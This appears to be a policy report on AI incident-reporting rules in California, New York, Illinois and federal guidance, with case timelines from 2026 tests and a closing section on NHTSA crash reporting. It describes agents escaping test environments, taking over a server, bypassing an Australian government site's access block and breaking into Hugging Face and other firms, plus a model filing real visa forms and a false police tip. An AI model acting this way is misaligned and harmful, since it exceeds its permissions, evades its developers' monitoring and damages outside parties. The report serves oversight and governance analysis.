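1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
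4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

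- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These definitions exclude most of the harms in the public databases. If a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine and the user dies, California's law probably does not require a report. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and a wrong answer is not a loss of control in the ordinary sense, although the act does not define "loss of control". In the EU, by contrast, a single death can be a serious incident.

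California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the state must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It need not include logs, the model version or an analysis of the cause, much of which the EU's Code of Practice requires. The act sets no minimum retention period for logs, so a log kept for only 30 days may expire before the state learns of the incident.

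Members of the public can use the same online portal to report incidents without going through the developer, but only the same four kinds of incident. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center describes the portal as confidential. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

The penalty for failing to report under California's act is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Only large frontier developers are liable, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under the act if they don't. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine per violation would be 0.005% of revenue, compared with up to 3%, or $600 million, under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

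### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. This version moved closer to California's law but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with its own act, which repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word.

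| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred | Developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
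| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois column, apart from the start date, comes from the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The National Law Review, a legal news site, gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the act as a whole but notes that many duties begin only in 2028. These include publishing a safety framework and hiring an independent auditor. The section on incident reports has no later date, so it should apply from the start of 2027.

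The details of New York's law come from summaries. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* identifies who receives the reports, BillTrack50 gives the penalties in the amending bill, and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the 24-hour limit. The wording of the reporting trigger comes from Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the version signed in December 2025, so the final text may differ.

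A reporting deadline can depend as much on what starts the clock as on the number of hours allowed. Suppose a developer's engineers find strong evidence in the logs on 1 June that an agent escaped its limits and injured a factory worker, and the company's formal review confirms this on 10 June. In Illinois the report is due on 4 June. In New York it is due on 13 June if the 72 hours run from the company's determination. In California it could be due on 16 June or 25 June, depending on whether the company "discovered" the incident when it found the evidence or when it confirmed it. The California and New York wording gives a company that wants more time a reason to review slowly. Illinois removes most of that incentive, but even there the 72 hours never begin if nobody examines the logs.

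### The attack on Hugging Face under California's law

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an OpenAI test, is a good case to try these definitions on because it was alarming but injured no one. Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 has no general exemption for tests, and it covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from deploying it. But even if the model was above the 10²⁶ threshold, the event may not fit any of the four clauses.

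The clause on model weights would not apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face, because the theft must result in death or bodily injury. The loss-of-control clause has the same requirement, although it otherwise fits the event much better. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is out of control on any ordinary reading.

The catastrophic-risk clause requires harm but not injury. The agents' conduct matches two items on its list, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control, but nothing known about the attack suggests more than $1 billion in damage. Because the act defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, the more natural reading is that such a risk materialises only when the harm is catastrophic. A regulator could still argue that the risk "materialised" once an unsupervised agent had attacked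 a real company, however small the damage.

The remaining clause, on deception, does not require harm. OpenAI could argue that an agent that escapes through a security flaw has bypassed a control without deceiving anyone. This argument would be much weaker if the agent had disguised its activity to get past OpenAI's monitors. The clause exempts evaluations only if they are designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, so a test of an agent's hacking skills would not automatically be exempt if the agent deceived OpenAI in order to escape. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An escape followed by a real attack seems fairly good evidence of that, but the developer makes the first judgement.

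OpenAI could therefore have reasonably concluded that it did not owe California a report. The outcome would probably be the same under the New York and Illinois laws, since they use essentially the same four clauses. A 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

### Proposals for a wider duty, and the objections

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine how California should implement its law in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that the state will need to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. They expect incidents such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases to become more frequent and more consequential. They also list how to triage incident information among the design choices that will shape California's approach for years. These are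 a think tank's recommendations, though one of the writers has since joined the office that receives the incident reports.

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review could lead to changes in which companies must report, but it is unlikely to widen what they must report because it need not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

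Lawmakers could remove the words about death and bodily injury from the loss-of-control clause. The clause would then probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But it might also cover an agent that briefly exceeds its permissions and deletes a test file, so it would need some other measure of seriousness. Lawmakers could also extend reporting laws to near misses, which GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

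Broader reporting requirements meet resistance over speed and cost. Fisher Phillips describes the 72-hour reporting deadline as one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations. The final law kept the deadline but cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The original bill would have allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

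The first report under the state laws needs only a few basic facts, and California and Illinois expressly allow developers to amend it. The usual objection to a short deadline, that a company must report before it understands what happened, therefore has limited force against these laws. The objection is stronger for near misses. A developer that runs thousands of agents may block many small attempts to exceed their permissions every day, and deciding within 72 hours which attempts to report could take staff away from fixing the underlying fault.

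California's legislature worried that strict rules would burden smaller companies behind the frontier, so the law uses thresholds based on computing power and revenue. As a result, a small developer's agent could cause a serious incident that nobody has to report.

Some of the opposition comes from the federal government. IAPP reports that the White House issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned in November that Congress might otherwise write a law that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

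### Federal laws that can apply to an AI incident

Federal law requires some reports, but the requirements depend on an incident's effect on investors or personal data, not on what the AI system did. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. As in New York, the deadline runs from the company's own determination. The materiality test also favours large companies. If an agent run by Google broke into a small firm, the damage could ruin the victim and still be too small to matter to investors in Google's parent company. The rule does not cover privately owned developers.

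All 50 states have laws that require companies to notify people, and in some cases regulators, when a breach exposes certain personal information. Federal statutes add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. If an AI agent steals customer records from another company, the duty to notify may well fall on the company that held the records, which may not know an AI agent was responsible. Regulators would then learn of the breach but not of the AI system's failure.

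The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that hides known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards, which gives developers a reason to be truthful but no deadline for reporting. The Justice Department can also prosecute crimes that involve AI. It said in guidance issued on 3 December 2026 that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

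These laws leave a gap for failures found in testing. A company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in a test if there was no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or violation of an industry's own rules, according to a Reuters article carried in September by CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. Regulators could learn from such failures before customers use the model.

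A bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A separate Senate proposal would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary of commerce could then demand evidence of their precautions, but the government would still need to know what to ask about. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

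### The White House accord and the demand for immediate disclosure

The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 it unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

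The accord supports independent auditors and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and calls for action on unintended behaviour by models. It is not legally binding, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an account of a Bloomberg story in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News.

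The administration also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which soon took a much firmer tone. In October Anthropic disclosed that, during testing, a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. The State Department processed none of the applications. The task force then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

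No general federal law requires such reports, although the word "must" suggests a legal duty. The task force did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to report. "Immediately" is also unclear because no starting point is given. A developer that notices an incident two months after it happens and reports it the same day could say that it complied.

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put its vice chair, Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. On 4 November he promised that the task force would publish a list of the laws that apply to AI developers within "the next week or two". CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that he described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November. In a marked change from October's warning, officials at that meeting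 also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that more companies would come forward.

Neither the list nor the reporting process appears to have been public by 5 December. The task force met six signatories of the accord on 3 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what they agreed:

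- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for these controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

These steps could help developers notice failures sooner, and an auditor may find some that staff missed. None of the announced milestones requires a company to report what it finds to the government.

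### Control incidents and near misses

The most useful federal contribution so far is a set of definitions. On 16 October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. The National Law Review reports the two main definitions. A control incident is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures, where these define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

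Neither definition requires injury or damage. Hoefer points out that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face easily fits the definition, and he considers the visa applications a close match.

The word "uninstructed" limits the definition to actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. Suppose an attacker uses hidden text on a web page to instruct a visiting agent to send its owner's customer files to a stranger, and the agent does so. This is not a control incident under the federal definition, because the attacker instructed the agent. The distinction helps engineers, since defending against hidden instructions is a different task from preventing an agent from exceeding its limits on its own. But the customers whose files leak suffer the same harm either way. Investigators may also need days to work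 out whether hidden text caused the action, so a reporting duty that depended on this distinction would encourage delay.

Here is how several events would probably fare under the California and federal definitions. The first two happened in developers' tests, and the other three are invented:

| Event | California's critical safety incident | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes |
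| Anthropic's model submits real visa applications | No | Yes |
| A firewall stops an agent that tries to leave its test environment | No, unless it deceived its developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | Near miss |
| Hidden text makes an agent leak customer files | No | No |
| A chatbot recommends a fatal dose to one user | Probably not | No |

The federal definition covers many failures that the state laws miss, but neither it nor the state laws cover a single death caused by a chatbot's bad advice. The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that this leaves out the organisations that agents have harmed. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October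 2026. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80. Part of the difference may come from how he counts, but the disclosed cases alone show that a duty to report control incidents would produce a steady flow of reports, at least from tests.

The practices also set a much higher standard of evidence than the state laws do. After an incident, a developer should preserve the model's weights, its test environment, and the actions its controls rejected, as far as they are needed for the investigation. Logs should be time-stamped, resistant to tampering, and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. The developer should check important facts with people and with models from a different family, because a closely related model might share the faults of the one under investigation.

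The practices recommend that a developer notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. After making any legally required reports, the developer should voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the public should receive details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". The published accounts of the practices mention no fixed number of days for these steps.

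NIST plans to go further for AI systems already in use. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will revise its general incident-response guidance and may add a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm, which could include the chatbot's fatal advice. NIST also plans to examine what AI logs should contain and how organisations should share evidence.

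State law could make federal guidance binding on some developers. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the document's standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option breaks California law if it fails to follow the guidance. New York and Illinois can also approve federal alternatives, but Illinois requires them to include independent audits. The October practices would probably not qualify because they lack a firm reporting deadline, but the process Michael is designing could if it includes one.

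## How long incidents take to be discovered and reported

The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines in US state law begin only once a developer has found an incident. Several cases from 2026 have enough published dates to measure how long discovery takes. All but one happened in developers' tests or training runs. The exception involves a ChatGPT account that OpenAI banned months before its owner carried out a mass shooting in Canada.

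### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills, has the most complete timeline. These dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and exchange notes on an improvised message board. An internal team notices some of this at around the same time. |
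| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal server. Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and shut it down. |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume on a rebuilt server, and agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
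| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July | A third alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff begin to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own models and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report. |

The break-in began on 11 July, and OpenAI learned of it nine days later, on 20 July. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

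Staff had seen agents reach the internet about 46 days before the break-in, and alerts had gone off 14 and six days before it. The nine days do not include these warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Staff at OpenAI looked at each warning but did not connect them. On 27 June the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a compromised server and fixed it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were using a message board, or why it mattered. The volume of data probably made the warnings harder to connect. OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the results, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

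Even the alert on 19 July was not about Hugging Face, but it led staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It had also reported the attack to the police, as Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

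OpenAI says that its new monitoring system, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for. That warning would also have been much shorter than the two weeks that staff had after the alert of 27 June.

The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert from the new system is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 27 June alert came from a different tool, but it was real, so applying the same rule to it would have stopped the test.

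### Delays in four other cases

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar failures. Anthropic also began reviewing its test transcripts in July, starting with tests of hacking skills and later adding other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet.

Anthropic's wider search uncovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted an invented sighting. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police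 spam filter had caught it, so investigators spent no time on it, but the department called the delay "unacceptable" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*).

An Anthropic model also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department during testing, but their dates are less certain. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), the model submitted 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026, and Anthropic told officials on 8 October. Hoefer gives the same two months but no year for August. According to a White House statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic discovered the applications in late September. If PJ Media has the year right, 19 of them went unnoticed for over a year.

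OpenAI's search turned up a breach in Australia. On 18 June, an agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicines when a government website blocked its access to some of the data. The agent bypassed the restriction and got into the system behind a Medicare statistics portal, where it accessed non-public files, though not individual medical records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August but did not notify the agency until 10 September, through a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report software flaws. Australia's signals intelligence agency learned of the breach five days later, and the prime minister made it public on 23 September.

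OpenAI has apologised and says it should have told Australia when it first learned of the suspected breach. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company waited because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give a full account. OpenAI again says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity.

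In Google's case, an outside company found the problem. In May, the security firm Irregular was testing a Gemini model that was supposed to have no internet access, but the connection was open and the model broke into three real companies' systems. Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, but it told the public only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it hadn't done so sooner because the break-ins had caused no harm, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). It also said the model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

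The table gives the delays in days. Delays in the last two columns start on the day the developer noticed the incident, and delays in the public column end on the day anyone first made the incident public.

| Test | Event | Detection delay | Until those affected knew | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July 2026 | 72 | 9 | 11 |
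| Anthropic: 19 visa forms | August 2025, if the year is right | About 385–425 | About 8–17 | About 9–18 |
| Anthropic: 1 visa form | May 2026 | About 115–150 | About 8–17 | About 9–18 |
| OpenAI: Australia | 18 June 2026 | 54 | 30 | 43 |
| Google: three companies | May 2026 | About 50–90 | Not published | About 50–60 |

In every case where the table gives both figures, the developer took longer to notice the failure than to tell those affected. Hugging Face is the only affected organisation known to have detected the problem on its own. The police, the State Department and the Australian government all appear to have learned what had happened from the developer, although the tip, the forms and the intrusion had reached their own systems.

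The table probably understates typical detection delays, because it can only include failures that somebody has found. Suppose 100 failures happen on 1 July, and developers find half of them after 30 days and the other half after a year. On 1 December, the average known delay would be 30 days, although the true average is almost 200.

The figures also may not apply to products in use. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors what its agents do internally on its coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face attack. But those safeguards are designed to catch dangerous actions by agents, so OpenAI's claim is little help in estimating how long a chatbot's bad medical advice would go unnoticed.

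### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and investigators identified the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account as being misused "in furtherance of violent activities", and OpenAI banned it. About a dozen employees debated what else to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged leaders to warn the police, but the leaders declined, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*.

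In February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the 18-year-old owner of the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims included five students and a teaching assistant at a school. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the attack.

OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it had not found credible or imminent planning. It also argued that too many referrals would do harm, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

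The concern about too many referrals is serious because attackers are so rare. Suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of their owners would go on to attack someone. If it referred all 10,000, the police would have to look into 2,000 people for every attacker. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". But the Tumbler Ridge account had met a much stricter standard, since human reviewers had examined it and some wanted to call the police. Referring only cases like this would produce far fewer false alarms.

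Nobody can know whether a referral from OpenAI would have prevented the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that the police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, though the guns were later returned. A referral might have given the police a reason to look into her case again.

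Soon after the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI to explain its safety procedures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised publicly. In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, and the suit alleges that the company never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). No ruling has been reported.

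The journalist Mark Follman has since revealed some of the conversations. The Canadian government said his findings raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and in late September he was still trying to get answers from the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) says the chatbot gave the shooter advice. If it did, OpenAI's records contained evidence that its own product had failed, as well as evidence that the user was dangerous.

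### What a shorter deadline can fix

These delays happened mainly because nobody looked, staff did not connect the signals, or the company judged the event too minor to report. A shorter legal deadline does not directly fix any of these causes, because it limits only the reporting delay, and only for events the company accepts it must report.

If a 72-hour deadline had applied from the day OpenAI found the breach, Australia would have heard about it after 57 days instead of 84. OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first, but that would not have been a good reason to wait, since a first report can be brief. For the Philadelphia police, the same deadline would have cut the total time only from 81 days to 75.

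The other 72 days in Philadelphia passed because nobody had looked at the transcript. Members of Congress suspect a similar problem behind three break-ins that Claude models committed, also during tests, and that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asks who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. It also asks again whether anyone had seen unusual activity before 23 July, a question Anthropic had not answered.

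A reporting deadline that ran from the date of the event would encourage companies to look sooner, but it would punish a company that searched its old records and found something. Requiring developers to review the transcripts of agents with internet access within a fixed time would be better. With a 30-day limit for review and a 72-hour deadline for reporting, Philadelphia and Australia would have heard within 33 days if the reviews had caught the failures. Software would have to do most of the reading, so the reviews would still miss some failures.

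In the Hugging Face case, people looked but did not connect what they saw. A 72-hour deadline for reporting harm would not have helped before 11 July, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A duty that also covered control incidents might have helped, because the agents' takeover of an internal server, which staff discovered on 5 July, seems to fit the federal definition. A report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. Whoever wrote it would have had to ask what else the agents had been doing, and might have found the observations from May and June. That is far from certain, since a rushed report could equally have described just one faulty server.

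The length of a reporting deadline makes no difference when a company judges an event too minor to report. Google did not think its break-ins warranted public disclosure. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki but did not disclose it because it did not consider this a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In Australia, OpenAI decided that its agents' activity on a fourth agency's site was not serious enough to disclose because it "seemed consistent with public access". In June 2025, the Tumbler Ridge account had not yet led to any known harm, so even a one-hour deadline for reporting harm would not have applied. A duty to warn the police about dangerous users would need its own threshold.

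OpenAI has begun to lower its threshold for disclosing incidents to the public. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. It said it would publish such reports regularly, and it is willing to do so before it has found the cause or a remedy. One of the six describes a minor failure from October 2025, when a model in a test uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI appears to have discovered this only on 25 May 2026, at least 206 days later, and the public learned of it after another 114 days.

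OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag a possible case, but the company's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it further. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). Until those criteria exist, OpenAI will judge whether its own incidents are serious enough to disclose.

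## Crash reporting for automated vehicles

Companies that put driving software on American roads have less room than OpenAI to decide which incidents matter. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes in which such software was driving or helping to drive. This Standing General Order is the longest-running requirement to report AI incidents for which the company usually holds the most detailed record.

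### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving, can steer and control speed at the same time but needs a driver who watches the road. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. The company doesn't have to work out whether the software was at fault.

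NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
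| Only property damage, over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | 15th of the next month, unless another vehicle hit the automated one | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice includes information from any source, such as a customer's complaint, a news article or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. The duty also covers prototypes, so a crash during a test on a public road counts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

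Under the August 2021 version, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten days, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the 2025 amendment replaced both steps with the five-day deadline. The amendment also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes whose only listed result was a tow, and many minor crashes of automated vehicles. Any fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore partly reflect the narrower rules.

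The order survived the change of administration, although a transition team had reportedly recommended scrapping it, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected requests to add near misses and mileage, mainly because of the extra work for companies, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The current workload is modest, since NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from 110 companies and estimates two hours for each, or about 175 hours per company. In June NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*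 (2026).

NHTSA publishes the reports in monthly data files. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objects that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

The written account of a crash can show whether the software or a person was driving. Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its robotaxi crash data, but the accounts were public by May 2026. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, they showed that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of the crashes. In one, the operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. Someone who saw only the other fields could easily have blamed the software.

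NHTSA also removes the day from every date in the public files, so outsiders cannot check whether a company met the five-day deadline, though they can spot a report that arrived months late.

### Why the company with better data looks worse

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, published these figures in March 2026 in a report on two fatal Ford crashes. More than half of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla also had the equipment for assisted driving.

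The NTSB doubts that differences in the systems' performance can explain such a large gap. A more likely cause is telemetry, the data a car sends to its maker. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported through telemetry, while Ford had not designed its data programmes to detect reportable crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that publishes the crash data, warns that a maker without good telemetry may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it.

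In a hypothetical example, carmaker A's cars transmit crash data automatically, while carmaker B relies mostly on its customers to call.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Reportable crashes | 200 | 200 |
| Share the company learns of | 95% | 10% |
| Reports filed | 190 | 20 |
| Reports per 100 million miles | 19 | 4 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 20 | 40 |

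B's cars crash twice as often per mile as A's, but A looks more dangerous because it files almost ten times as many reports. Dividing by mileage reduces the distortion, but A still has nearly five times as many reports per mile. If B installed telemetry as good as A's, its reports would rise from 20 to 190 with no additional crashes.

A fair comparison therefore needs each company's mileage and the share of its crashes that it learns of. NHTSA could estimate that share from police records. If the police had linked 50 crashes to B's system and B had reported only five of them, B's share would be roughly 10%. However, the police often can't tell whether the system was on.

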